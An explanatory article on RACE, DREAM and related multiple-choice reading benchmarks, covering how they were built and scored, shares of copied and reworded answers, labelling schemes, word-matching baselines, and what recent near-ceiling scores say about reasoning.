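# Shortcut answers in multiple-choice reading comprehension benchmarks: what scores on RACE, DREAM and similar tests show about reasoning

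## RACE, DREAM and how multiple-choice reading tests are scored

A multiple-choice reading comprehension test gives the reader a text, a question about it and a short list of possible answers, only one of which is correct. Schools use such tests to examine pupils, especially in foreign languages. Since about 2013, researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have also used them to measure how well programs understand what they read. They collect thousands of questions with known answers into a benchmark, a fixed set that anyone can use to score a program and compare it with others. Two of the best known, RACE (2017) and DREAM (2019), come from English exams for Chinese learners. Most of their correct answers reword the text instead of copying it, which their creators took as a sign that a program would have to reason to find them.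 Programs now answer more than 90% of the questions correctly, but whether that amounts to reasoning depends on how they find the answers.

### What an item looks like

The paper that introduced RACE (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) includes a very short example. One sentence in the passage gives a park's opening hours as 8 am to 5 pm, and the question is an incomplete sentence about how many hours a day the park is open. The options are eight, nine, ten and eleven. The one option that is correct according to the exam's answer key, here nine, is called the keyed answer. The others are distractors, wrong options that the exam's author wrote to look plausible. "Eight" is probably the most tempting because the figure 8 appears in the passage. The passage doesn't give the total, so the reader has to calculate it from the opening hours.

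The items in DREAM have the same parts, except that the passage is a conversation. *DREAM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces one in which a woman mentions that tomorrow is Christmas Day, and a man replies that his birthday is two days away. The reader must choose the date of his birthday from 25, 26 and 27 December. This requires knowing when Christmas falls, going back a day to find today's date, and adding two days. A reader who settles on Christmas itself will choose the 25th, and one who counts two days from Christmas instead of from today will choose the 27th.

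### Where the questions come from

To build RACE, Lai and colleagues gathered 137,918 passages with 519,878 questions from three free Chinese websites that carry English exams written by teachers. They then removed much of this material, including duplicate passages, questions that did not have exactly four options, and anything that depended on a picture or a table. They also dropped questions containing the words "underlined" or "paragraph", because plain text loses underlining and paragraph breaks. One website stored its answer keys as images, so they ran two character-recognition programs over them and kept only the answers both agreed on.

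Less than a fifth of the questions were kept, leaving 97,687 on 27,933 passages. RACE-M contains the 28,293 from middle-school exams, for pupils aged 12 to 15, and RACE-H contains the 69,394 from high-school exams, for ages 15 to 18. The high-school passages average 353 words and the middle-school passages 231. The subjects range from news and stories to advertisements and philosophy, but the English is simpler than in a newspaper because the pupils are learning it as a foreign language. Lai and colleagues set aside 4,934 questions for testing trained programs and 4,887 for tuning, and left the remaining 87,866 for training.

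DREAM is about a tenth the size of RACE, with 10,197 questions on 6,444 dialogues. Its test set has 2,041 questions. Sun and colleagues took the material from the Chinese college entrance examination, the College English Test and similar exams, including practice papers. Some of it was originally written for listening exercises. A typical dialogue has two speakers, fewer than five turns and about 86 words. To give every question three options, the team deleted surplus wrong answers at random, which will sometimes have removed the one that fooled the most people.

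Teachers wrote the questions in both RACE and DREAM to find out which pupils had understood an English text. They had no reason to guard against a program that could learn their habits from tens of thousands of questions.

Several other benchmarks use the same format:

- MCTest (2013) is the forerunner, with 500 stories at the level of a seven-year-old and 2,000 four-option questions.
- MCScript (2018) has short accounts of everyday activities, with questions that draw on common knowledge of how such activities usually go.
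- Cosmos QA (2019) uses personal stories from blogs and asks about causes and consequences that the writer left unstated.
- ReClor (2020) takes logical-reasoning questions from admission tests for business and law schools.

### Accuracy, chance level and ceiling

All these tests are scored by accuracy, the share of questions for which the program picks the answer marked correct. A program typically computes a number for each option and chooses the option with the highest. The fine-tuned model in the DREAM paper, for instance, takes the dialogue, the question and one option as a single string, repeats this for each of the three options, and compares the results. The program does not have to give a reason for its choice or point to a sentence that supports it.

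An accuracy figure means little without the chance level, the accuracy of random guessing. That is 25% on RACE, with four options, and 33.3% on DREAM, with three. Exam boards have an old correction for this. Suppose a reader knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. With *n* options, the expected accuracy is

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*, which gives *k* = (*a* − 1/*n*)/(1 − 1/*n*).

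An accuracy of 50% then corresponds to knowing a third of the answers on RACE but only a quarter on DREAM. The correction is valid only if a reader either knows the answer or guesses blindly. A reader who never knows the answer but can always rule out two of the four options on RACE will also score 50% on average, which the formula converts to knowing a third of the answers.

The ceiling on a RACE score is the share of valid questions, meaning those with one unambiguous correct answer. Lai and colleagues first tried to measure human performance directly by giving 500 questions to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with two workers per question. The workers scored 85.1% on the middle-school part (RACE-M) and 69.4% on the high-school part (RACE-H). Their overall score was 73.3%, which matches an average that weights RACE-H three times as heavily as RACE-M. Lai and colleagues doubted that every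 worker had read the long passages carefully, so they also checked by hand how many questions were valid. They judged 94.5% valid overall (95.4% for RACE-M and 94.2% for RACE-H). Their paper calls this figure the "ceiling human performance", though no person had achieved it.

For DREAM, two annotators answered a quarter of the test questions and averaged 95.5%, against a ceiling of 98.6%. The 73.3% for RACE came from crowd workers paid by the passage, while DREAM's annotators were working on a research project, and the two tests also give different numbers of options. The gap between the scores therefore doesn't show that RACE is far harder for people. The 73.3% is best taken as the score of people working in a hurry. A program could also score above the ceiling by guessing the keyed answers to faulty questions.

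### The argument from reworded answers

In SQuAD, a large 2016 benchmark based on Wikipedia articles, the answer to every question is a stretch of words from the article. Lai and colleagues, who introduced RACE, objected that a program can solve many such questions without deeper reasoning, by finding the part of the passage that most resembles the question and copying from it. In RACE, the exam's author could word the correct option freely. Sun and colleagues, who introduced DREAM, made the same point about their test. The large majority of correct options in both benchmarks do not appear word for word in the text, so a program that looks for a copied answer will usually find none.

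Lai and colleagues offered two further pieces of evidence. Mechanical Turk workers had also labelled each question by the kind of thinking it required, and they put 59.2% of RACE questions into categories that require reasoning, compared with 20.5% of SQuAD questions in an earlier study. The best programs of the time did badly on RACE.

Rewording the answers stops a program from finding their exact words in the passage. That shows the questions require reasoning only if no other shortcut works, and neither paper tested this thoroughly. The labels record how a person judged each question, and a program may reach the same option another way. The low scores were evidence about the programs of 2017, and scores have since risen, but the claim that the questions require reasoning is still repeated. The *RACE-H* page in a collection of ready-to-run AI evaluations hosted by the UK government, with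 a changelog that runs to February 2026, describes the questions as not mere text spans, "hence answering them requires reasoning".

### Scores from 2017 to 2026

In 2017, the best program that Lai and colleagues tried on RACE scored 44.1%, or about 25% after correction for guessing. It was a neural network trained on RACE's training questions, and it went over the passage several times, giving more weight to the words most relevant to the question.

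Two years later the best system in the DREAM paper scored 59.5% on that benchmark. It combined the votes of four programs, three of them versions of a fine-tuned language model, which is trained first on a large body of general text (pretraining) and then on the benchmark's own questions. Sun and colleagues tested how much pretraining contributed. A single fine-tuned model scored 57.6% on the development questions, which they used for tuning. The same network scored 36.2%, barely above chance, when they started it from random values instead of pretraining it. About six thousand training questions were evidently far too few to learn the task from scratch, and nearly all of the model's ability on DREAM came from the thousands of books it was pretrained on.

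Larger pretrained models then quickly closed most of the gap on RACE. Codesota's *Reading Comprehension*, a site that collects published results, dates two scores to 2019: 83.2% for RoBERTa and 89.4% for an ensemble (a group of models that vote) based on ALBERT. HyperAI's *Reading Comprehension On Race*, a similar list, gives 90.9% for an ensemble based on Megatron-BERT. All three scores are well above the Turkers'. Progress on DREAM took a little longer. The top model on a copy of the *DREAM* leaderboard, also based on ALBERT, reached 92.6% in June 2022, three points below the human annotators.

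Language models no longer need fine-tuning to score this well. The chip company NVIDIA tested ten models, its own and several rivals', on RACE for three reports in 2026: *Nemotron 3 Super* (April), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October). All ten are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and NVIDIA tested them as base models, before the training that turns a language model into an assistant. The test was zero-shot, meaning that the prompt contained no worked examples.

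| Base model | Accuracy on RACE | NVIDIA's report |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 93.30% | June 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 93.21% | June 2026 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 92.15% | June 2026 |
| GLM-4.5 | 92.15% | June 2026 |
| Kimi K2 | 91.96% | June 2026 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 91.39% | October 2026 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 91.00% | April 2026 |
| Ling-flash-2.0 | 90.10% | April 2026 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 89.50% | April 2026 |
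| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 87.85% | October 2026 |

NVIDIA does not specify which part of RACE these figures cover. However, every score in the June and October reports equals, to the second decimal, a whole number of correct answers out of 1,045, which is the number of passages in the RACE-H test set. The software therefore probably asked one question per high-school passage. If it did, the scores should be compared with the high-school figures, 69.4% for the Turkers and 94.2% for the ceiling, and the best models are within a point of the ceiling. With 1,045 questions, the margin of error is about 1.6 points either way, and the five models in the June report are 14 questions apart from best to worst, so their order means very little. Scores on the full test set, like those from 2019, are not strictly comparable with these.

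The zero-shot prompts contained no example questions, but at least two of the models in the table had also trained on many questions in the style of RACE before the test. NVIDIA's account of how it trained Nemotron 3 Super describes about 3.5 million synthetic multiple-choice questions, which other language models wrote by imitating questions from a collection that includes RACE and MCTest. Nemotron 3.5 Super started from that model.

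No RACE scores appear to be public for the GPT, Claude and Gemini models of 2025 and 2026, and no DREAM scores appear to be public for any language model from those years. Scores on both tests are already close to the ceiling, so neither can measure much about the strongest models. RACE is now used mainly as one of many checks on base models.

### The routes to a right answer

Lai and colleagues' main sample passage tells how Sir Rowland Hill thought of the postage stamp after watching a girl in an English village turn away a letter. One question is where or how the first stamp was made, and the options are "in England", "in America", "by Alice" and "in 1910". Lai and colleagues gave it as an example of "detail reasoning", where the answer is in the passage but can't be found simply by matching the question against the text. The reader is supposed to infer it from the village, the government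 that accepted Hill's plan and the stamp that followed in 1840.

Anyone who has heard of the Penny Black can answer the question about the first postage stamp without looking at the passage. A program that only checks which options share words with the text will find England and Alice there, but not America or 1910, so it has to guess between two options. Knowing that one person does not usually make a country's first postage stamp alone would rule out Alice.

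Each of these is a shortcut, a way of reaching the keyed answer without using the skill the question was meant to test. Some shortcuts, as with the Penny Black, work because of regularities in language and the world. Others depend on a dataset artefact, a pattern introduced when the dataset was made that gives away answers. For example, if teachers tended to write the correct option more carefully, and so at greater length, than the distractors, a program could learn to prefer long options and gain points without reading the passages.

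A program may find the keyed answer by matching words, using one sentence where the question calls for several, picking up cues in the options, or drawing on prior knowledge. It may also read the passage and reason, as the teachers intended. Each method earns the same point, so an accuracy of 93% could come from any mixture of them. Interpreting a score therefore requires estimating how much of it each shortcut could produce alone and how much only reading can explain.

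## Copied and reworded answers: definitions and shares

The RACE and DREAM papers cite the wording of the correct answers as evidence that the questions require reasoning. Checking that inference requires measuring how many of the answers are in fact reworded, and how many of the questions need more than finding a sentence and recognising it in other words. Researchers have published figures on both, but several depend heavily on who did the labelling and what rules they followed.

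### What counts as a copied answer

An extractive, or copied, answer is a correct answer that appears in the passage as a span (an unbroken run of words). An abstractive, or reworded, answer is a correct answer whose wording does not appear as a span. In one DREAM item, a man says he is interested in renting a two-bedroom apartment. The question asks what kind of room he wants to rent, and the correct answer, "A two-bedroom apartment", is copied. Another DREAM question asks about a man's birthday. The correct answer, 26 December, is reworded because neither speaker mentions the date.

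The definition applies only to the keyed answer, so the distractors can be copied, reworded or a mixture. The copied words can come from any part of the passage. In the RACE passage about the first postage stamp, the keyed answer "in England" counts as copied because the story opens in a small village in England, although that phrase describes where a mail coach was standing and the passage never states where the stamp was made.

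Whether an answer counts as copied can also depend on how strictly one compares it with the passage. For *CoQA*, Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) collected 127,000 questions from conversations in which one crowd worker asked about a passage and another answered. If one ignores capital letters and punctuation, 66.8% of the answers are spans of the passage, but only 37% match exactly.

### Shares in five benchmarks

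Sun and colleagues compared DREAM with four other benchmarks, using the keyed option as the answer in the multiple-choice tests:

| Benchmark | Copied | Reworded | Average answer length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 100.0% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| NarrativeQA | 73.6% | 26.4% | 4.7 |
| CoQA | 66.8% | 33.2% | 2.7 |
| DREAM | 16.3% | 83.7% | 5.3 |
| RACE | 13.0% | 87.0% | 5.3 |

SQuAD's share is 100% because its format requires every answer to be a stretch of the article. CoQA's share is high for a similar reason. Annotators highlighted the part of the passage that supported their answer, software copied those words into the answer box, and the annotators then edited them to sound natural, usually with small changes.

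The figure for NarrativeQA is probably a mistake. For *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) asked crowd workers to write questions and answers about books and films, working from plot summaries. A program reads the summary in one version of the benchmark and the whole book or script in the other. Kočiský and colleagues found that 44.05% of the answers were spans of the summaries and 29.57% were spans of the full stories. Sun and colleagues seem to have added these numbers, which total 73.62%. The sum has no useful meaning, because it counts an answer twice if it appears in both texts, as a character's name can. The correct share is 44% for the summary version and 30% for the full-story version, so most NarrativeQA answers are reworded, contrary to the table. Even 44% is high given that the software stopped workers from copying, but the answers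 are short and about 30% of the questions ask for a person, who usually has only one name.

The 13.0% for RACE comes only from Sun and colleagues' table, since Lai and colleagues published no count of copied answers. It gets some support from C3, a benchmark of 19,577 questions from exams for foreign learners of Chinese, which several members of the DREAM team later built. *Investigating Prior Knowledge for Challenging Chinese Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2019) describes C3 as a counterpart to RACE and DREAM. In C3, 80.4% of the correct answers are reworded. Writers of language exams evidently reword most of their answers, presumably because pupils could otherwise scan the text for the right option. The gap between the two exam benchmarks and the others is therefore real, but smaller than it looks in the table.

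### Reworded answers that need no inference, and copied answers that do

Reworded answers in CoQA can stay very close to the passage. In 100 conversations, Reddy and colleagues examined the answers that were not spans of the passage. "Yes" made up 48.5% and "no" 30.3%. Another 14.3% were spans that workers had edited for fluency, and more than two-thirds of those edits added or removed a single word. The rest involved counting (5.1%) or choosing between alternatives in the question (1.8%).

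Yes-or-no answers can count as reworded whether the question is easy or hard. One CoQA question asks whether a health website is optimised for mobile devices, and the passage mentions a version of the site "optimized for display on mobile devices". Another asks whether a man was loud and boisterous, which the reader has to infer from a sentence about him dropping his feet as softly as a cat.

A question with a copied answer can still require reasoning, because it may be hard to tell which span is the right one. Every answer in NewsQA, a benchmark of questions about CNN news articles, is copied, as in SQuAD. Yet in an earlier study that Lai and colleagues cite, annotators judged that 33.9% of NewsQA questions required reasoning.

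The wording of the answer and the amount of text that the reader has to combine are thus separate properties, and RACE and DREAM between them contain all four combinations:

| | One sentence is enough | Several sentences needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Copied answer** | DREAM: what kind of room does the man want to rent? "A two-bedroom apartment", from his own words | RACE: where was the first postage stamp made? "In England", from the village, the government that accepted the plan and the stamp that followed |
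| **Reworded answer** | RACE: how many hours a day is the park open? "Nine", from "8 am to 5 pm" | DREAM: when is the man's birthday? 26 December, from "tomorrow is Christmas Day" and a birthday "in two days" (25 − 1 + 2 = 26) |

The table leaves out a third property, which is whether answering takes more than a knowledge of English. The park question needs only one sentence from the passage, but the reader still has to calculate. In an invented example, a passage about a museum contains the sentence "Children pay nothing", and the correct answer to a question about the price of a child's ticket is "It is free". This answer is also reworded and comes from one sentence, but a reader needs only to know English to recognise it. The argument from reworded answers overlooks questions like this one. Estimates of how common they are in RACE and DREAM depend on how people have labelled the questions.

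### How crowd workers labelled RACE

Lai and colleagues borrowed a scheme of five question types from earlier studies of news benchmarks and listed them in order of difficulty:

- **Word matching:** the question exactly matches a span of the passage, and the answer is obvious.
- **Paraphrasing:** exactly one sentence implies or paraphrases the question, and the reader can take the answer from that sentence.
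- **Single-sentence reasoning:** the reader has to infer the answer from one sentence, for example because the sentence only partly overlaps with the question.
- **Multi-sentence reasoning:** the reader has to combine information from several sentences.
- **Insufficient or ambiguous:** the passage gives no answer or more than one.

The labels come from the Mechanical Turk workers who answered 500 of RACE's questions, five on each of 50 middle-school and 50 high-school passages.

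| Type | RACE-M | RACE-H | RACE overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 29.4% | 11.3% | 15.8% |
| Paraphrasing | 14.8% | 20.6% | 19.2% |
| Single-sentence reasoning | 31.3% | 34.1% | 33.4% |
| Multi-sentence reasoning | 22.6% | 26.9% | 25.8% |
| Insufficient or ambiguous | 1.8% | 7.1% | 5.8% |

The overall column again gives RACE-H three times the weight of RACE-M. The last row agrees well with Lai and colleagues' own check, in which 5.5% of questions were invalid.

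The other rows are harder to trust because the workers got almost a third of the high-school questions wrong, and someone who chose the wrong option is poorly placed to judge what it takes to reach the right one. Lai and colleagues also didn't report how often the two workers on each question agreed.

### A minimum for reworded answers without inference

Even so, the labels give a first estimate of how many reworded answers need no inference. Word matching and paraphrasing together make up 35.0% of RACE, while only 13.0% of RACE's answers are copied. If *m* is the share of questions that need at most a paraphrase and *c* is the share with copied answers, then copied answers can account for no more than *c* of the *m*. The remainder have reworded answers:

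reworded and at most a paraphrase ≥ *m* − *c* = 35.0% − 13.0% = 22.0%.

At least 22% of RACE questions have a reworded answer but need no inference. Since 87% of RACE questions have reworded answers, that is at least a quarter of them.

The share would be 22% only if every copied answer belonged to an easy question. Some do not, such as the answer to the postage stamp question, which Lai and colleagues classed as reasoning. If copied answers were as common among the easy questions as among the others, the share would be 87% of 35.0%, or about 30%. The share cannot exceed 35.0%.

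This calculation assumes that the two samples are comparable. The 35.0% comes from 500 questions, all on passages with exactly five questions, while the 13.0% describes the whole benchmark. The 35.0% has a sampling error of about five points either way, and that alone could lower the minimum to 17%.

Taken literally, the definition of a paraphrasing question requires that the reader can copy the answer from a single sentence. That made sense for the news benchmarks, where all the answers are copied. If the workers had applied it strictly to RACE, almost every question they labelled as word matching or paraphrasing would have a copied answer, and copied answers would make up about 35% of the total. The actual share is 13.0%, so the workers must have accepted options that restate the sentence. Some of these restatements may differ from the passage only by an article or a verb ending, which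 is enough for an answer to count as reworded.

### How Sun and colleagues labelled DREAM

For DREAM, two annotators labelled a random quarter of the development and test questions, about 1,020 questions. They agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) of 0.67 on the development questions and 0.68 on the test questions.

The main division is between matching and reasoning questions. Matching combines RACE's word matching and paraphrasing, and reasoning covers everything else. A reasoning question can belong to several subtypes, so the subtype counts add up to more than the total.

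| Type | Share of DREAM questions |
|---|---|
| Matching | 11.7% |
| Reasoning | 88.3% |
| – Summary (needs the whole dialogue) | 12.1% |
| – Logic (needs several sentences) | 72.5% |
| – Arithmetic | 4.4% |
| – Commonsense | 33.7% |
| Single sentence | 15.4% |
| Multiple sentences | 84.6% |

To keep the labelling consistent, Sun and colleagues used "logic" for any question that needs more than one sentence and isn't a summary question. The 72.5% labelled "logic" therefore don't all necessarily call for a logical deduction. The 84.6% for multiple sentences is the sum of the summary and logic shares.

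Commonsense questions require knowledge that the dialogue leaves out. For example, a speaker who says cola tastes like medicine probably doesn't like it. The birthday question counts as logic, arithmetic and commonsense at once.

In DREAM, copied answers (16.3%) outnumber matching questions (11.7%), so at least 4.6% of questions have a copied answer but need more than matching. Unlike the RACE figures, these set no minimum for the share of questions with reworded answers that need no inference.

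### Why 25.8% and 84.6% are not comparable

The share of questions labelled as multi-sentence is more than three times as large in DREAM as in RACE, but much of this difference comes from the labelling. RACE's crowd workers had to pick one of five types. One was for faulty questions, and multi-sentence reasoning was the hardest of the other four. DREAM's annotators labelled a question multi-sentence whenever one sentence was not enough to answer it, whether or not combining the sentences took any reasoning. The labellers differed too. A hurried crowd worker may stop at the first sentence that seems to support an answer, while a more careful annotator would notice a second one.

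Dialogue also adds to the count, because it can spread one fact over two sentences. A story might state in a single sentence that Anna is going to the dentist. In a conversation, one speaker may ask Anna where she is going and Anna may reply "To the dentist" (again an invented example). The fact is no harder to understand in this form.

In the C3 paper, Sun and colleagues labelled 150 questions from each benchmark under a single set of rules, counting the smallest number of sentences that support the correct option, explicitly or implicitly. They found that 75.3% of the RACE questions and 88.0% of the DREAM questions needed more than one sentence. The gap between the two benchmarks shrinks from 59 points to 13, almost entirely because the RACE figure triples. With samples this small, the margin of error on the gap is about nine points, so DREAM probably has more multi-sentence questions,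 but not by much. Agreement between the annotators was slightly lower than on DREAM, with a kappa of 0.62. All these labels record what a careful person thought the reader needed, and only an experiment can show whether a program needs the extra sentences.

The C3 labels give a minimum of about 44%, twice the earlier figure of 22%. Sun and colleagues recorded what kind of knowledge each question requires. Of the RACE questions, 14.7% needed only an exact or near match with the passage, and 42.0% needed only a knowledge of English, such as synonyms, idioms, negation and sentence structure. The other 43.3% needed general knowledge about the world, a broad category that covers arithmetic, cause and effect, and anything that the text implies without stating. None needed specialist knowledge. By these labels, a reader could answer 56.7% of RACE questions by matching or restating the text, often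 across more than one sentence. Subtracting the 13.0% of copied answers leaves about 44%.

The share of questions labelled as matching can change a great deal with the definition. In *Native Chinese Reader*, Xu, Liu and colleagues introduced a harder benchmark based on the Chinese exams that native speakers take in high school. For comparison, they also labelled 600 questions from C3 and classed 47.8% as matching. C3's creators had labelled 600 questions themselves and found 13.2%. Xu and colleagues counted a question as matching if the answer came directly from a short span or a single sentence, while C3's creators required the words to match exactly or almost exactly.

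### EMBRACE's stricter scale

The most detailed labels for RACE come from Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye (2023), in *EMBRACE*, a study of the RACE-H test set. Zyrianova did most of the labelling and had taught English as a foreign language. The team adapted a scale from research on adult and school literacy, which rates how closely one piece of text corresponds to another:

- **Literal match:** the words are the same, apart from trivial differences such as contractions.
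- **Synonymous match:** the words or grammar differ but the meaning is identical.
- **Low-level inference:** the reader has to put information together, for example by working out what a pronoun refers to, linking a cause to its effect or turning a statement into its opposite.
- **High-level inference:** the reader needs something besides reading, such as a calculation or background knowledge, or has to work out an unstated purpose.

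Zyrianova and colleagues applied the scale twice to each question, once to the link between question and passage and once to the link between passage and answer. A question scores 0.5 points if both links are literal matches, 3 if both need low-level inference, and 5 if both need high-level inference. The park question would score 4 because the answer takes a calculation, even though the sentence that supports it is very easy to find.

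The team set aside questions with serious errors and some other groups that the scale didn't suit, which left 1,181 of the 3,498 questions. The largest category, 474 questions (40%), needed low-level inference on both sides. Fewer than 100 (under 8.5%) needed only literal or synonymous matches. The crowd workers had put 31.9% of RACE-H questions in the two closest categories, word matching and paraphrasing.

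If the EMBRACE figure is right, the 22% minimum no longer holds, because copied answers, at 13.0% of RACE, would outnumber questions without inference and the subtraction would give a negative number. But EMBRACE sets a very low threshold for inference. In the apartment question, the reader has to work out that the "I" in the dialogue is the man in the question. That arguably makes it low-level inference, though Sun and colleagues use the same question to illustrate matching. Exam designers have good reason to track pronouns, which can confuse beginning language learners, but a program looking for a shortcut can ignore the pronoun and match the words "two-bedroom apartment". EMBRACE's low-level inference is therefore too broad a category to count as reasoning when estimating how much a shortcut could achieve.

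### Labelling wording and sentences separately

Hwang, Kim and Lee (2025) point out in *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* that the RACE scheme has another weakness. It merges two dimensions into one list, so a question that needs two sentences but no inference has no natural place in it. Hwang and colleagues labelled the dimensions separately. They used questions from RACE++, an extension of RACE that includes college exams. They chose questions that ask which of four statements about the passage is true, and treated each statement as a separate item.

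Three experts, who had tutored students for English exams or written exam questions, labelled the statements. They kept only those where at least two of them agreed. Where a statement was false, they changed it as little as possible to make it true and labelled the corrected version. A pronoun with an obvious referent did not count as a second sentence. The passages supported 631 statements in all, counting the corrected ones. Subtracting the single-sentence statements from Hwang and colleagues' totals gives the second row:

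| | Word matching | Paraphrase | Inference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 109 | 133 | 146 | 388 |
| Several sentences | 14 | 56 | 173 | 243 |

Statements that draw on several sentences need inference more often (71%) than those that draw on one (38%). But 70 statements draw on several sentences without needing inference, and 146 need inference from a single sentence.

These labels allow a direct count of reworded answers that need no inference. All 189 paraphrases count, because a paraphrase by definition replaces words from the passage. So do the 36 word-matching statements that use the passage's words in a different order. Together these are 225 of the 631 statements, or 36%. The share for all keyed answers in RACE may differ, because these statements come from one kind of question and annotators had corrected 266 of them from false to true. Still, 36% is well above the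 22% minimum from the crowd workers' labels, and it comes from experts who were labelling this specific distinction.

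## How far word matching can carry a score

Running a program that can only match words is a more direct check than people's labels. Any score it gets above chance must come from matching.

Word matching means choosing the option that shares the most words with the passage, or with the part of the passage nearest the question's words. The crudest version ignores the question and picks the option with the most words that appear anywhere in the passage. Sun and colleagues tried this on DREAM and got 42.0% of the test questions right, almost nine points above chance.

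### The sliding window

Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013), in *MCTest*, devised a version that also uses the question. It scores each option in four steps:

1. Collect the distinct words of the question and the option in one set, *T*.
2. Give every word *w* in the passage a weight that depends on *C*(*w*), the number of times it occurs there: *ic*(*w*) = log(1 + 1/*C*(*w*)). A word that occurs once weighs 0.693 and a word that occurs twelve times weighs 0.080, so common words like "to" count for little.
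3. Place a window over the start of the passage, as many words long as there are words in *T*, and add up the weights of the words inside it that belong to *T*. Move the window along by one word and repeat until it reaches the end.
4. Take the highest total as the option's score.

If *W*ⱼ is the *j*th word of the passage and |*T*| the number of words in *T*, the score is

*sw* = maxⱼ Σₖ *ic*(*W*ⱼ₊ₖ), for *k* = 1, …, |*T*|, counting only those words *W*ⱼ₊ₖ that belong to *T*.

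The program chooses the option with the highest score. *T* includes the question's words for every option, so only an option's own words can raise its score above the others, and they help most when they appear near the question's words in the passage. Lai and colleagues used the same method on RACE, but chose the window length based on performance on the training and development questions.

A window misses connections that span more words than it holds. Richardson and colleagues therefore added a variant that subtracts a penalty for distance. The program ignores very common words such as "the" and looks for the question word and the option word that stand closest together in the passage. The penalty is

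*d* = *δ*/(*N* − 1),

where *δ* is the distance between those two words plus one, and *N* is the number of words in the passage. If none of the question's words, or none of the option's own words, occur in the passage, the penalty is 1. The final score is *sw* − *d*.

### A worked example

Another question on the DREAM dialogue about the man's birthday is "How will the man go to his wife's parents' home?", with the options "By train", "By bus" and "By plane". The man says that he and his wife planned to take the train, but that she suggested going to the airport because so many people would be travelling. The keyed answer is "By plane".

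If "wife's" counts as two words, as it does in most text-processing software, the question and any one option together contain 13 distinct words, so the window is 13 words long. In the dialogue, "train" and "go" each occur once (weight 0.693), "wife" twice (0.405), "the" six times (0.154) and "to" twelve times (0.080).

| Option | Matching words in the best window | *sw* | *d* | *sw* − *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
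| By train | train, the, wife, go | 1.95 | 0.04 | 1.91 |
| By bus | the, wife, go, to, the | 1.49 | 1 | 0.49 |
| By plane | the, wife, go, to, the | 1.49 | 1 | 0.49 |

Both versions of the program choose "By train". The words "by", "bus" and "plane" never occur in the dialogue, so the bus and plane options score only for the question's words and receive the full distance penalty. A window that gives "By plane" its top score ends on "airport", the evidence for the right answer, but the program gives no credit for it because "airport" and "plane" are different words. The program also cannot detect that the "but" after "train" cancels the plan.

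### What the matching programs scored

Lai et al. and Sun et al. tested the sliding window and several neural readers, which are networks trained only on the benchmark's own questions. The Gated-Attention Reader scored 44.1% on RACE in 2017. The Stanford Attentive Reader works similarly but reads the passage only once. Co-Matching, the strongest reader of its kind at the time, matches the question and the answer option against the passage together.

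| Program | MCTest | RACE | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 25.0% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Counting shared words | – | – | 42.0% |
| Sliding window | 51.5% | 32.2% | 42.5% |
| Sliding window with distance | – | – | 44.6% |
| Stanford Attentive Reader | – | 43.3% | 39.8% |
| Gated-Attention Reader | – | 44.1% | 41.3% |
| Co-Matching | – | – | 45.5% |

The MCTest figure, which Lai and colleagues took from earlier work, is probably low. The benchmark's own results page, *Machine Comprehension Test (MCTest)*, lists the sliding window at 54.28% and 58.26% on the benchmark's two question sets, and at 59.93% and 68.02% with the distance penalty. A 2016 neural network on the same page scored 52.9% and 63.1%, lower on both sets than the sliding window with the distance penalty.

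After correction for guessing, the sliding window's scores correspond to knowing about 35% of the answers on MCTest, 14% on DREAM and 10% on RACE. Lai and colleagues concluded from the drop between MCTest and RACE that RACE requires more reasoning. Word matching does solve far fewer questions in RACE, but MCTest's stories are for seven-year-olds, so a test can require more reasoning than MCTest without requiring much.

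Lai and colleagues also compared RACE with two benchmarks in which the reader fills in a missing word, dividing the sliding window's accuracy by that of random guessing. The window beat guessing by 28.6% on RACE, by 50% on Who-did-What (news articles), and by 58.5% and 92.2% on two parts of the Children's Book Test. They took the smaller improvement on RACE to mean that simple matching solves fewer of its questions. However, the Children's Book Test has ten options per question, so random guessing scores only about 10%, and a small gain looks large as a ratio. After the correction for guessing, the window scores about 10% on RACE, 24% on Who-did-What, and 7% and 10% on the two parts of the Children's Book Test. Matching therefore works less well on RACE than on Who-did-What, but about as well as on the Children's Book Test.

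Within RACE, the sliding window scored 37.3% on the middle-school questions and 30.4% on the high-school questions. In *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested two simpler matching programs on 800 high-school questions, which they had adapted from the RACE test set for an eye-tracking study. Each program compared every content word in an option with every content word in the passage and chose the option with the highest average similarity. The program that measured similarity of spelling scored 25.6%, and the one that measured similarity of meaning scored 27.3%. Random guessing on 800 questions usually scores between 22% and 28%, so neither result is distinguishable from chance.

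Zou and colleagues concluded that word-level matching cannot answer these questions, but their programs processed the whole passage at once and left out the question. The sliding window searches for the part of the passage where the question's words and the option's words occur together. It scored 30.4% on the full high-school test set of 3,498 questions, clearly above chance but only by about five points.

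### Why similar scores need not mean similar methods

On DREAM, Co-Matching beat the sliding window with distance by 0.9 points, or about 18 of 2,041 questions, and the other two neural readers scored lower than counting shared words. Sun and colleagues inferred that such models mainly exploit surface information in the text. That is plausible, but two programs can have the same accuracy while answering different questions correctly, and they did not report how much the programs' correct answers overlapped.

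On RACE the neural readers were 11 or 12 points ahead of the sliding window. The difference is most likely due to the amount of training data, since RACE has about 14 times as many training questions as DREAM. From RACE, the readers evidently learned to do something that a sliding window cannot, which could be finding the relevant sentence more reliably or exploiting a habit of the teachers who wrote the options.

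### Splitting a score into copied and reworded answers

A benchmark's accuracy is the average of its accuracy on copied and on reworded answers, weighted by how common each is. If *c* is the share of copied answers, *a*₍c₎ the accuracy on them and *a*₍r₎ the accuracy on reworded answers, then

*a* = *c* × *a*₍c₎ + (1 − *c*) × *a*₍r₎.

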